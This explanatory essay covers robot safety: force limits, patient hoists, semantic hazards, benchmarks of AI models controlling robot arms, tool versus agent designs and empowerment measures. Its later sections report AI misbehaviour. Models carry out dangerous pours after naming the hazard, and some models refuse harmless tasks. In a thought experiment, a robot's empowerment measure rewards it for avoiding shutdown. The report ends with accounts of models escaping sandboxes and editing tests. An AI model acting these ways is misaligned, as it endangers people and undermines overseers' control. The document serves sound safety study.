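That is a reason to keep the operator at a distance, though, which doesn't always require motors. In the late 1940s Raymond Goertz of Argonne National Laboratory built mechanical arms that reached through a shielded wall and copied the operator's movements on the other side. The operator supplied the energy by hand and could feel some of the resistance. Motors become necessary when the site is too far away for a linkage or the load is too heavy.

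Even at a site with no people, a robot has to use its strength carefully. In November 2024 TEPCO, the operator of the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi plant, used a remote-controlled telescopic device to remove its first sample of melted fuel. The sample weighed about 0.7 grams, out of an estimated 880 tonnes of melted fuel. Earlier robots had become stuck inside the reactors, where nobody could go to free them. A robot may therefore need to be strong enough to clear debris and gentle enough not to bring more of it down.

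### Moving a patient from bed to chair

Patient lifting is a harder case than any of these tasks because the robot's strength has to act directly on a vulnerable person. Caregivers clearly need help with lifting. *Experimental investigation of a powered lifting assistance device introducing direct touch between* cites a survey in which 84.2% of caregivers had suffered low back pain. *Caregiving activities causing occupational low back pain in Japanese social welfare facilities* reports government figures showing that moves between bed and wheelchair caused 43% of the back-pain cases from transferring people in Japanese care facilities.

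Suppose a 75 kg patient can't stand, and a carer has to move them from a bed to a chair. The carer could use a hoist with a hand pump, a hoist with a motor, or an autonomous robot that lifts the patient in its arms.

The carer can supply the energy. Raising the patient by half a metre takes

75 × 9.8 × 0.5 = 368 joules,

or about 12 joules for each of 30 strokes of the pump, before friction. A motor that does it in 20 seconds needs to deliver only 18 watts. All three machines must hold up about 735 newtons, the patient's weight, but none of them has to be powerful in the sense of delivering energy quickly.

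If the machine does nothing, the carer may lift the patient by hand. The review *Occupational physical demands in eldercare workers* describes measurements on 20 Canadian care workers. The peak compression on the lower spine was 5,092 newtons when one person lifted a patient and 3,164 newtons when two shared the lift. Only the shared lift stayed below the limit of about 3,400 newtons that US occupational health researchers recommend. Leaving the patient in bed also does harm. Rory Cooper, who develops assistive technology in Pittsburgh, says in *JOURNEY OF INNOVATION* that people often move into nursing homes because their families can no longer help them in and out of bed.

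The patient and the carer are both within reach of all three machines. The force limits for accidental contact can't be applied to lifting, because the machine has to push up with five times the force they allow against a chest. A sling makes this force tolerable by spreading it over the back and thighs, and a hoist moves slowly along a simple path. An autonomous robot has to find safe places to hold a body that may be frail, in pain or moving unexpectedly, and its arms can reach further than a hoist's.

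If the sling looks wrong after the first few centimetres, the carer can lower the patient again, but nobody can undo a fall or a twisted shoulder. With either hoist, the carer sees each stage before starting the next, whereas a robot that plans and carries out the whole transfer may cause an injury before anyone can react. If the power fails, most hoists stay where they are and have a manual way to lower the patient, but a robot that has to balance could fall with the patient in its arms.

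The hand pump would be the weaker device, and it should be mechanically sufficient, but staff may avoid equipment that is slow to use. *Chronic non-specific low back pain influences mechanics during walking and transferring load* cites research in which an unpowered aid for repositioning patients took so long that nurses preferred to work by hand. In *Perceived health, musculoskeletal disorders, work conditions and safety climate in relation to*, a survey of 1,214 health workers, 22% moved patients without any aids at least every working day. A hoist protects workers' backs only if they use it, so a small motor may improve safety by making them more likely to do so.

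On this evidence the powered hoist is the best choice for a busy ward. The motor adds little danger because it is slow, and a person still directs each step. A patient who can press a button could operate the hoist and gain some of the control that a powered wheelchair gives. As long as a carer is there anyway, the autonomous robot adds risks without removing any burden that the hoist doesn't already remove.

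Several facts would change this verdict. A patient who can take some weight on their legs may need only a sliding board or a standing frame. In a home with one transfer a day, the hand pump's slowness hardly matters, and it has no battery to go flat. Space and money also matter. *Action and lumbar forces during hospital bed handling* notes that powered bed movers are expensive, don't fit every bed and are awkward in lifts. A hoist is also no use if it won't fit beside the bed.

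The absence of a carer would be the most important change. Someone who lives alone and can't get up without help may reasonably accept more risk from a machine than a hospital would. Cooper's group has designed a tablet-controlled robotic wheelchair and bed that move together to transfer a person between them without lifting. Because the person stays supported throughout, such a system might give someone living alone independence at less risk than a robot with arms would.

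A robot with arms would need a long record before it deserved the same trust. Someone who is transferred four times a day is transferred 1,460 times a year, so a robot that dropped a patient once in 10,000 transfers would drop that person about once every seven years. A care home with 50 such residents could expect about seven falls a year. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate was lower than one in 10,000, the maker would need about 30,000 transfers without a fall, with patients as heavy, frail and unpredictable as the robot's intended users.

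## What harm can a physically weak robot still do?

Lifting a patient takes hundreds of newtons, but many dangerous actions take very little force. Pressing a switch with 5 newtons over half a centimetre uses 0.025 joules. If the switch turns on a 2,000-watt cooker ring, the ring gives off 1.2 million joules in ten minutes. Even the 0.4 joules that a 4 kg robot is allowed to carry near a person's trapped chest would be enough for sixteen such presses.

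This matters most for general-purpose robots, which take instructions in ordinary language and may handle anything in a building. The designer of a factory arm can list what it will touch, but nobody can do that for a robot that cleans a kitchen.

### From an instruction to a movement

Many general-purpose robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in images and text and produces movements. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a report by Google DeepMind's robotics team, describes one that works in a repeating cycle:

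1. The robot sends its camera images and a written instruction to a large network in a data centre.
2. That network processes them and passes the result to a smaller network on the robot's own computer.
3. The smaller network turns the result into an action chunk, a short series of movement commands.
4. The robot carries out the commands, and new camera images start the next cycle.

Turning images into commands takes about a quarter of a second. The commands come in chunks of several, so the robot can still carry out 50 a second. But an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels 12.5 cm before it can react to anything new.

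The team trained the model on thousands of hours of people operating robots by remote control, along with web pages, pictures and computer code. Other robots use a general AI model as a planner, which processes images and calls ready-made skills such as "pick", "place" and "pour". Ordinary robot software then works out the joint movements.

A force limit acts at the end of either process. It compares quantities such as torque and speed with fixed maximums, which are the same whether the gripper is holding a bottle of water or a bottle of bleach. Holding up a half-litre bottle takes about 5 newtons in both cases.

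*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples of dangerous actions that need little strength. A robot cleaning a kitchen could mix bleach and ammonia, producing toxic gas. A robot could also switch off a building's electricity, which is safe only during scheduled maintenance, or hand an infant uncut blueberries, which can cause choking.

Sinha and colleagues distinguish physical safety, keeping the robot and its surroundings out of unsafe physical states, from semantic safety, which depends on what objects are and what people do with them. Engineers can often write the conditions for physical safety as a formula, as they do for the software filters that keep a robot arm away from a worker. A formula for whether blueberries endanger a child would need the child's age, whether someone had cut the fruit, and how likely the child was to eat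 it. Sinha and colleagues see the two as a spectrum, since a semantic hazard such as poison gas also does physical harm. Semantic hazards depend more on context, and the harm tends to come later.

### Harms that need little force

**Energy in the surroundings.** Stoves, vehicles and electrical systems hold far more energy than a weak robot's motors can supply. If a robot releases the handbrake of a 1,500 kg car on a slope, the car gains about 14,700 joules for every metre it drops. A robot can also do harm by cutting off power, for example to a lift or a medical device.

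**Tools.** The German Aerospace Center's tests showed that even a lightweight arm can drive a sharp tool deep into soft tissue. A robot may also cause harm without pressing. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who founded a research group on the safety of AI-run robots, mention a robot that hands a knife to a toddler, a danger that a check of contact forces would miss. Their claim that existing standards cover only immediate harm on impact is overstated, because industrial standards also deal with hazards such as hot workpieces.

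**Omissions.** A weak robot can do harm by failing to act, such as by leaving a blanket on a heater or not calling for help when someone collapses. Its weakness makes some omissions unavoidable. A robot that can lift only 2 kg can't pull a heavy shelf off a person, though it could still raise the alarm.

A robot with weak motors can still record private information. Sinha and colleagues cite a 2020 case in which a robot vacuum cleaner recorded a woman on the toilet. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, point out that a robot, unlike a fixed security camera, can carry its cameras and microphones around a home. Someone with access to the data could follow a person's movements day and night.

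**Many robots** can combine their force. Ten that can each push with 100 newtons can together hold a door shut with 1,000. Robots that run the same model can also make the same mistakes. If 10,000 home robots each do 20 tasks a day, they do 73 million a year, so one dangerous mistake per million tasks would mean 73 such mistakes a year. Stopping them may also be slow. Alt and colleagues expect that shutting down a fleet could require visits to many homes and workplaces. A permanent network connection would make shutdown quicker but give attackers a way in.

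Sinha and colleagues also warn that robots might secretly coordinate against their users. The research they cite involves language models and simpler learning systems, so it is weaker evidence about robots in homes than the record of privacy breaches is.

### Do AI models recognise physical danger?

If limiting a robot's strength can't prevent these harms, its AI model has to recognise them. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of this called ASIMOV-2.0, based partly on American hospital emergency records. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a grandmother's pill in his mouth. People supplied the correct answers, and the researchers dropped cases where those people disagreed too much.

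| Task | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the likeliest injury from four | 319 written scenarios | Three leading models averaged 92.3% |
| Judge how a proposed action changes the risk | The same scenarios | The best score was 74% |
| Find the last moment to prevent an injury | 287 AI-generated videos, some with no real danger | Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average |
| Obey a rule about the robot's own limits | 164 pairs of images and rules | Models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

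The models had a lot of knowledge about accidents but were worse at applying it to actions. An error of 0.75 seconds is long for a robot, since a glass that slips off a 90 cm worktop hits the floor in 0.43 seconds. Smaller models generally scored lower, but robots need models that respond quickly and can run on board.

Google's researchers used Google models to generate the scenarios and videos, which may have helped Gemini. Their results also come from models available in September 2025. Encouragingly, training a model on 200 further examples gave it the lowest rule-breaking rate of all.

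*Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for a newer robot-reasoning model, reports significant gains in following safety instructions and monitoring people's safety. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* calls it "our safest model". But the model card tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare and any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, says that passing ASIMOV-Agentic, a later version of the test, doesn't certify a complete robot or determine what it may do at a particular site.

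### What happens when the model controls the arm?

A model that gives sensible answers about danger may still act dangerously. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on the same five tasks, given both as text requests and as instructions to a two-armed robot. The tasks included stabbing a baby doll, putting a can of compressed air on a burner, putting a lithium power bank in water, and pouring bleach and ammonia into one cup.

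The models refused 73% of the text requests but only 19% of the tasks in which they used camera images to move a simulated robot's grippers. Six of them controlled the real robot the same way and refused 18% of 612 trials. Three also controlled its joints directly and refused 41% of those 252 trials.

Poor vision explains only part of this. In one comparison, the models received the same list of objects whether they were only describing what the robot would do or controlling it in simulation. They refused the burner task in 51 of 70 samples when describing it, but never when controlling the robot. On the real robot, Claude Fable 5.1 read both cleaning-fluid labels in 21 of 22 trials, but went ahead with the pour in 18 of those 21.

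Each task had only one wording and some of the groups were small, so the percentages could change a lot with other tasks. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that a second study also found evidence of the gap between text and action. It recommends testing the whole sequence, from recognising a risk to stopping in time.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on instructions that sound harmless. In one task, the robot has to clear a knife off a chopping board, but the only free surface is a child's toy box. In another, it has to mix a laboratory solution from two bottles, which hold bleach and hydrochloric acid. Each task comes in six forms, from a chat question to control of a simulated arm, and every form includes the information that reveals the danger.

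The share of dangerous tasks that ended in the harmful action, including cases where the model refused at first, rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the arm. All of the increase came from three models whose developers publish their internal settings for anyone to use. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, went from 2% to 80%. Two GPT models stayed at or below 10% throughout, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranged from 11% to 31% with no clear trend.

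In 73% of the unsafe cases across all six forms, the model pointed out the hazard before acting. DeepSeek's model noted that the bleach and acid would release chlorine gas, poured them together anyway, and planned to mention the gas in its report.

A robot that refuses more often could also cause harm in a home by failing to act. With the simulated arm, the two GPT models left 20% and 28% of the harmless comparison tasks unfinished, although some of these failures came from the simulator. When a dangerous task had a safe solution, they still declined or asked a question in 84% of cases.

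Models from OpenAI and Anthropic did much worse in Sun and colleagues' tests than in Alt's. The two studies used different tasks and partly different models. Alt's models called ready-made skills and could look up what laboratory containers held, whereas most of Sun and colleagues' trials required a model to guide the gripper directly. Good results with one robot and set of controls therefore don't show that a model will be safe with another. Alt's study also used only eleven tasks and no real robot.

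### What a weak body still prevents

These failures also strengthen the case for weak motors. A model that can name a hazard and then ignore it should not be trusted to keep a strong arm away from someone's head. Perlo and colleagues report that researchers have also induced AI-run robots to accept harmful instructions. A small motor limits the force of a blow whether the model has made a mistake or an attacker has taken control. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, call a robot's physical layer "the last line of defense against physical harm".

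Weakness can also prevent some indirect harm. A robot that can lift only 20 newtons can't pick up a full five-litre container of bleach, which weighs about 50 newtons, and it may not be able to turn a stiff gas valve. Parents already use latches and caps to keep toddlers away from dangerous things, but a robot may work out how a latch opens, so the latch must take more force to open than the robot can exert. This is much easier to arrange for a weak robot than for a strong one.

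### Limits that software can't raise

A weak body protects people from compromised software only if the software can't make it stronger. In an electric motor, the current determines the torque and the supply voltage determines the top speed. Suppose a motor produces 0.1 newton metres per ampere, its gearbox multiplies this by 50, and the robot's hand is half a metre from the joint. A circuit that holds the current to 2 amperes limits the force at the hand to

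0.1 × 2 × 50 ÷ 0.5 = 20 newtons.

With a 9-volt supply, the same motor can turn at no more than 90 radians per second, so the hand's top speed is

90 ÷ 50 × 0.5 = 0.9 m/s.

If fixed electrical parts set both values, no software update can raise them. For a 4 kg robot, a speed of 0.9 m/s is just within the limit for a brief blow to a chest that is free to move, but more than twice the limit for a trapped forearm. In an arm with several joints, the joints' speeds can also add up.

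Feng and colleagues propose hardware that blocks unsafe commands and software that checks plans against physical limits and the context. Sinha and colleagues suggest soft materials, sensors that collect less private information, and hardware that detects faked camera images or physical tampering. These measures and locks on dangerous equipment address different harms.

| Measure | What it can prevent or reduce | What it leaves |
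|---|---|---|
| Fixed current and voltage limits | Hard blows and strong squeezing, even with hacked software | Cuts, poisoning, fires, omissions and spying |
| Soft covering | Some of the force of a blow | Harm that doesn't come from the robot hitting someone |
| Mechanical stops on the arm's reach | Contact with people and switches beyond the stops | Harm with anything still within reach |
| Locks on stoves, medicines and main switches | Use of those items | Hazards that nobody thought to lock up |
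| Sensors that record less detail | Some invasions of privacy | Harmful movements, and perhaps more missed hazards |
| Checks for faked images and tampering | Some attacks | Mistakes by an uncompromised model |

Most of these measures stop the robot from doing something, so they can't make it call for help. Protecting someone when the robot fails to call requires a separate alarm or another person.

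Another objection to hardware limits, from Alt and colleagues, is that a robot with capable hands might alter its own body. Even a weak hand can undo a small screw. Designers can make this harder by sealing the limiting circuit in the base, out of the arm's reach, and making the power shut off if anything opens the seal. But another robot or a person could still reach the circuit.

Software could also check what an action means. *LEASH* (2026) proposes a layer that does this, and finds that safety checks in existing systems for AI-controlled robots cover at most collisions, the robot's working area and the size of its movements. Alt suggests a monitor that compares each pour or placement with records of what the containers hold. It could catch the bleach and acid if the records were correct, but not an unlabelled bottle. An attacker who controlled the monitor could switch it off.

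### Can weak motors support a safety case?

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a safety case as a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Some safety cases for AI use an inability argument, which claims that the model can't do a certain harmful thing. The evidence for that claim can go out of date, because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and a supplier may make updates that the robot's owner doesn't control.

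A robot maker could avoid this difficulty by arguing from the motors instead of the model. For the robot with the 20-newton hand, the argument would need to establish four things:

1. Measurements in every posture confirm the limits on force and speed.
2. An inspection of the circuits shows that software can't change those limits.
3. The limits are low enough for every part of the body that the robot could hit or trap.
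4. Nothing within the robot's reach can turn a weak movement into a serious injury.

The example robot fails the third step if it can reach a face, where the speed limit is far below 0.9 m/s. Its designer would have to slow it down or restrict its reach. Once the robot passes the first three steps, changing its AI model doesn't affect those results as long as the hardware stays the same.

The fourth step depends on where the robot works. It is realistic for a robot that sorts soft parcels in an enclosed area. In a family kitchen it becomes false as soon as someone leaves a knife on the table or turns on the stove, so the maker also needs evidence about how the model behaves.

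Sinha and colleagues expect a safety case for a general-purpose robot to rely heavily on tests, mostly in simulation or with written questions because testing with real hazards is too dangerous. As with robots that lift patients, this could take many tests. Showing with 95% confidence that a model makes fewer than one dangerous mistake in 100,000 tasks would require about 300,000 realistic tasks with no dangerous mistakes. If the robot had weak motors, its maker could focus those tests on dangers involving stoves, chemicals and small children instead of hard collisions.

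## Should a robot's initiative be limited as well as its strength?

A robot with a small motor can still turn on a stove at the wrong moment. Requiring it to ask first might prevent this, and would limit the robot's initiative without reducing its strength.

Some systems only answer questions, such as how to clean a kitchen, and a person does the cleaning. Others carry out one order at a time. A robot of this kind picks up a cup when someone tells it to and then waits. A robot that pursues a goal needs only the instruction to clean the kitchen, then plans the steps and carries them out itself. Researchers usually call the question-answering kind a tool or an oracle, and the goal-pursuing kind an agent.

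A goal leaves more for the robot to fill in than an order does. Sinha and colleagues point out that "clean the kitchen" comes with unstated expectations. Someone who gives 40 separate orders supplies those expectations along the way, but giving that many orders takes time.

### What does permission cost?

Suppose cleaning the kitchen takes 40 steps, and the robot needs 30 seconds for each. If a person spends 20 seconds approving each step, the approvals alone take

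40 × 20 = 800 seconds,

or more than 13 minutes. Most of the steps, such as moving a plate, are easy to reverse. If only four steps are irreversible, such as throwing food away or pouring out a chemical, the robot could ask about those and nothing else.

| When the robot asks | Robot's work | Person's approvals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every step | 20 min | 13 min 20 s | 33 min 20 s |
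| Before four irreversible steps | 20 min | 1 min 20 s | 21 min 20 s |
| Never | 20 min | None | 20 min |

If the robot asks for approval at every step, its owner spends two-thirds as long answering as the robot spends working, so many owners would rather clean the kitchen themselves. Owners could also rush, taking 2 seconds per approval instead of 20. All 40 approvals would then take only 80 seconds, but few people can judge a chemical hazard in 2 seconds. If one proposal in 2,000 is dangerous, someone who reviews 40 a day will see one about every seven weeks, after a long run of harmless ones. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, warns in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people check a system's answers less as they come to use and trust it more.

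Asking only before irreversible steps makes better use of the person's attention, but the robot has to recognise those steps. If it recognises each of the four in a cleaning 95% of the time, it will miss at least one in about 19% of cleanings. Over a year of daily cleaning, it will take about 73 irreversible steps without approval. Most would do little harm, but the steps it misses may be the ones it understands least.

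A step can also become irreversible because of an earlier one. Pouring bleach into an empty bucket does no damage until the robot adds another cleaner. A fixed list of things that always need permission, such as the stove, cleaning chemicals and the rubbish bin, would reduce reliance on the robot's judgment. The robot could add items to the list but not remove them. The list works for hazards that someone has thought of and the robot can identify.

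Even if a person approves a robot's plan, the robot may act differently. Sinha and colleagues describe robots whose stated reasoning is sensible but whose actions contradict it. The software that drives the motors therefore has to check each movement against the approved step.

The approvals would take some people much longer than 13 minutes. Someone who needs a minute to give each approval through a speech device would spend 40 minutes on 40 of them, and may need the robot more than anyone else.

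Requiring permission also doesn't work in an emergency. Scientific American's *Asimov's Laws Won't Stop Robots from Harming Humans* gives the example of a care robot that might need to catch an old person who falls. Nobody could approve the catch in time. A robot with little initiative would therefore still need to be able to do a few things unasked, such as calling for help or moving out of someone's way.

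### An AI that only advises

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential case for AI without initiative in 2012. He was criticising a research group that he thought had assumed advanced AI would have to be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces his argument.

Karnofsky's tool and agent both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, using the data they have. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool gives the user a clear summary of the action, its likely effects and the alternatives. Google Maps, for example, is a tool that scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

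The forum post *Tools versus agents* describes a hypothetical AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and produces two plans, to kill everyone or to cure all diseases. An agent that scored the first plan higher would carry it out, whereas a person reading both plans would reject the first.

Karnofsky distinguished his tool from the oracles other researchers had discussed, which were AIs with their own aims that people would have to confine or design very carefully to get helpful answers. He argued that a tool has no aims, so it may misunderstand a question but has no reason to trick anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the group Karnofsky was criticising, instead classed such a system as a planning oracle that doesn't modify itself, in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*.

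A tool can give dangerous advice without deceiving anyone, because its summary may leave out a drawback that nothing in its instructions marked as important. One reader of Karnofsky's argument replied with a story about a program that offers peace on Earth at the press of a key. Two years later the only sound is crickets, implying that the plan brought peace by killing everyone.

Another objection is that a tool may need to act to gather information. Karnofsky replied that the tool can treat its data as fixed and recommend collecting more, and that people can relax their checks once a type of request has proved safe. For a robot, even looking inside a cupboard is a physical action, so it would need either to make many requests or to have standing permission to open doors.

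His argument also depends on separating the calculation from the action. That is possible when an AI planner lists steps in words for other software to carry out, but much harder with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images directly into movement commands. An engineer can withhold those commands from the motors, but a person can't judge 50 sets of joint movements a second.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants to keep AI powerful but limit how much it does on its own. In *Engineering the future*, from Keep The Future Human, he sees the greatest danger in systems that combine autonomy, generality and high capability. He would still allow "general passive 'oracles'" and highly capable systems for narrow tasks.

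Aguirre wants people to make the important decisions, and he wants any remaining autonomy to come with a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He hopes that mathematical proofs can eventually supply such guarantees, for example that a person can always shut a system down. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but he calls the larger project very ambitious. He also admits that relying on tools would delay some medical advances. When he asks whether society can manage powerful tools, he answers only "maybe".

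Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and several colleagues proposed a non-agentic "Scientist AI" in 2025. It would explain what it observes and estimate probabilities, but it would have no goals to pursue in the world. One proposed use is to guard an agent by estimating how likely an action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the probability is too high.

In the kitchen, such a guard could check the robot's choice of which steps need permission, since a robot that asks only four times may leave out a step that needed it. To be much help, the guard would have to fail on different steps from the robot. If both rely on the same blurred image of a label, they may make the same mistake.

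### Using only as much intelligence as the job needs

A robot's designer can calculate how much force a task needs and choose motors that supply little more. The LessWrong post *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie* suggests limiting an AI's intelligence in a similar way. In its example, an AI has to find a plan to collect 10,080 paperclips. A separate system that only makes predictions estimates each plan's chance of success. The AI loses points for the computing time it uses, and stops when it finds a plan with a 90% chance of success.

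A fixed target matters because an instruction to collect as many paperclips as possible has no natural stopping point. Stopping at 90% also removes the robot's incentive to keep improving a plan that is already good enough, for instance by building elaborate sensors to recount the paperclips.

But readers of the post pointed out that the quickest plan to find isn't necessarily the safest. A robot rewarded for quickly finding a way to clear a worktop might sweep everything on it into the bin. The post also raises the possibility that the AI will plan to run a slightly altered copy of itself without the penalty. Nobody knows how much computing power a kitchen robot needs to notice every hazard. If it has too little, it may carry on and make a dangerous mistake, whereas a robot whose motor is too small leaves the load on the floor.

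Limits can make a system more useful by making it easier to trust. Grace (2026) points out in *When will AI surpass us at being limited?* that people would rather babysit a child who doesn't know how to pick locks or set fires. A company may likewise prefer a human accountant to an AI that could hack its accounts. A robot that can't open the front door may therefore be easier to sell to a family, even though it can't take in a parcel.

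### Do tools stay tools?

Branwen argues that tools will become agents because agents have two advantages over them, one of which is economic. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one stage of a process helps less and less as the other stages come to dominate the total time. If people account for half of the delay in a trading system's decisions, even an infinitely fast computer can only double its speed.

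By the same rule, a robot that asks before all 40 steps can't finish in less than 13 minutes and 20 seconds. Making it infinitely fast would speed up the job only 2.5 times, compared with 16 times if it asked before only four steps. The same ratios limit how many robots one person can supervise. With perfect timing, one supervisor could keep two robots working if they ask before every step, or 16 if they ask only four times each.

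In chess, human help eventually became a drawback. Branwen describes contests in which people played with the help of programs. At first, skilled players chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking the wrong move, increasingly decided games.

This pressure varies by task. A trading firm can lose money in milliseconds, while a family loses little if a kitchen robot takes another minute. Chess has a clear measure of success, so users of chess programs could establish that human choices had become a drawback. Success is harder to measure in a kitchen, where a robot can finish quickly but throw away a letter its owner wanted to keep. Branwen's economic argument is therefore strongest for warehouses and cleaning companies, where time costs money and one supervisor may watch many robots.

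The other advantage is intelligence. Branwen argues that a system learns better if it can choose what to examine, which examples to train on and when to look something up. He gives many cases in which choosing the next observation makes learning more efficient. An agent can also do everything a tool can, since it can decline to act.

However, most of those choices take place inside a computer. An AI can select its own training examples without being allowed to move an arm. Robots do need some physical exploration, since opening a drawer is the surest way to learn what is in it, but a robot can be allowed to look without being allowed to rearrange the contents.

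A tool may also recommend that the user give it more initiative. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* notes that the user's resources include the AI itself, so the most effective plan may be to let it act. Someone who asks how to keep the kitchen clean with the least effort might be told to let the robot decide everything. This advice could be honest and even correct on average. The user can refuse it, but has to remember why the robot's initiative was limited.

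### Can training make an AI passive?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that developers can produce a capable AI that does only what people ask, as they explain in *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue first that passivity conflicts with usefulness. Some AIs have acted lazily, and their developers retrained them to try harder. Difficult work such as developing medical cures takes perseverance and initiative, so developers will train for both.

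They also argue that developers can't reliably train an AI to have a particular temperament. After xAI told its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, the chatbot started calling itself "MechaHitler". Another page of the supplement, *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, describes an OpenAI model, o1, that escaped its test environment to fix broken tests.

Limiting a robot's initiative can make it less useful, but how much this matters depends on the job. Developing a drug may take months of choices that nobody can list in advance. Cleaning a kitchen takes persistence, but the task is short, and the robot can stop when the worktops are clean. It could keep trying to remove a stain without having permission to use a new chemical.

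The Grok example shows that an instruction can have unintended effects, but it concerns what a chatbot wrote, not how much it did without being asked. Alt's tests are more relevant, because the two GPT models that rarely did harm also left some harmless tasks unfinished. Training had apparently made them cautious, but not only about harmful tasks.

Developers can limit a robot's initiative through hardware as well as through the AI's training. If a hold-to-run switch is wired directly to the motor supply, the motors run only while someone keeps it pressed, whatever the AI was trained to do. This limits initiative physically, as a small motor limits force. Holding the switch takes the person's whole attention, so it suits a short, dangerous step better than an hour of housework. A software rule requiring the robot to get permission is more convenient, but it can fail along with the rest of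 the software.

### A robot that keeps people's options open

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, propose giving a robot more initiative, but directing it towards preserving what people are able to do. They call their measure empowerment. It is the largest amount of information that someone's possible actions could carry into what that person perceives a set time later:

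empowerment = max I(A; S).

A stands for the person's actions and S for what they perceive afterwards. I is the mutual information between the two, in bits, and the maximum covers every way in which the person might choose. If actions have certain outcomes, the formula reduces to

empowerment = log₂ (number of distinguishable outcomes).

If a person on a floor of square tiles can stay still or move one tile in any of four directions, they have five possible outcomes, so their empowerment over one step is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. A robot standing on an adjacent tile removes one outcome, which lowers the figure to 2 bits. A person who can't move at all has one outcome and zero bits. Over two steps in an open space, the person can reach 13 tiles, which gives about 3.7 bits. Randomness lowers empowerment because the person has less control over where they end up.

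The robot predicts how each of its actions would change this number and chooses the best one. In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser blocks a person's path but can't harm the robot. The robot's best position is in the beam, where its body blocks the laser and lets the person pass. The robot prefers this position only when the person is near enough to use the gap. Standing right beside the person scores badly because the robot would be in their way.

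An essay in Scientific American by one of the Hertfordshire researchers behind the idea gives the example of an object falling toward someone. A rule against pushing people would prevent a robot from pushing the person out of the way. A robot that protects empowerment would normally avoid pushing people too, but it could do so here because a serious injury would limit the person's options far more than a shove would.

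This works only if the robot looks far enough ahead. If the object will land in three steps and the robot predicts only two, the robot has no reason to push. Salge and Polani acknowledge that the method is best suited to immediate effects. They compare longer-term problems to environmental law, which limits what people may do now to prevent damage later. Looking further ahead makes the calculation much slower. The robot also needs a good model of what people can perceive and do.

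The essay also discusses the film *I, Robot*, in which robots confine people to protect them, and argues that confinement would reduce people's empowerment. That is correct if the danger comes from a person's own choices, because the formula assumes the person could choose any action, so an extra option can never lower their score. But if there is a fire in the corridor, the robot might hold the door shut against someone who has good reason to go through it.

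The same feature makes the measure unreliable for protecting children. A knife on a low table adds to what a toddler can do, so the robot has no reason to put it away until an injury is close. The formula also counts options whether or not anyone wants them. Someone who asks the robot to lock away their cigarettes wants fewer options, and Grace notes that making a commitment usually means giving up options.

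Salge and Polani also calculate the robot's own empowerment, to give it a reason to avoid damage and stay in working order. This can conflict with human control, because a robot that follows this measure alone has a reason to avoid being stopped. In one simulation, a safety system switches the robot off when a person comes near, so the robot's empowerment is zero near people and it does best by keeping away from them.

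Salge and Polani counter this with a third measure, the influence of the person's actions on what the robot perceives. It is highest when the robot is in a ring around the person at the shutdown distance, where the person can stop it by stepping forward, so it rewards the robot for staying within people's control. The robot's behaviour depends on how its designer weighs the three measures. Salge and Polani present only proof-of-principle scenarios, and the idea is more useful for choosing between harmless ways to do a job than for replacing a stop button.

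### Have developers accepted the cost?

In 2026 the leading AI companies restricted what some of their models could do on the internet. Although the restrictions didn't involve robots, they test Branwen's claim that competition pushes developers to build systems that take more action.

In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox, an isolated software environment, and breached the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited that breach and early evidence that Astra, one of the company's upcoming models, might have critical hacking abilities. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety.

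On 20 September another model exploited a wrong setting to reach the internet, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* calls this the company's second pause in three months.

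The pause was short, with training and internal use resuming on 1 October, according to NDTV. On 23 October OpenAI announced a longer-lasting restriction. It would train its most advanced models without internet access until it had adequate safeguards. The models still use browsers and other tools, but inside an offline copy of the web (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's released agents can still browse the real web.

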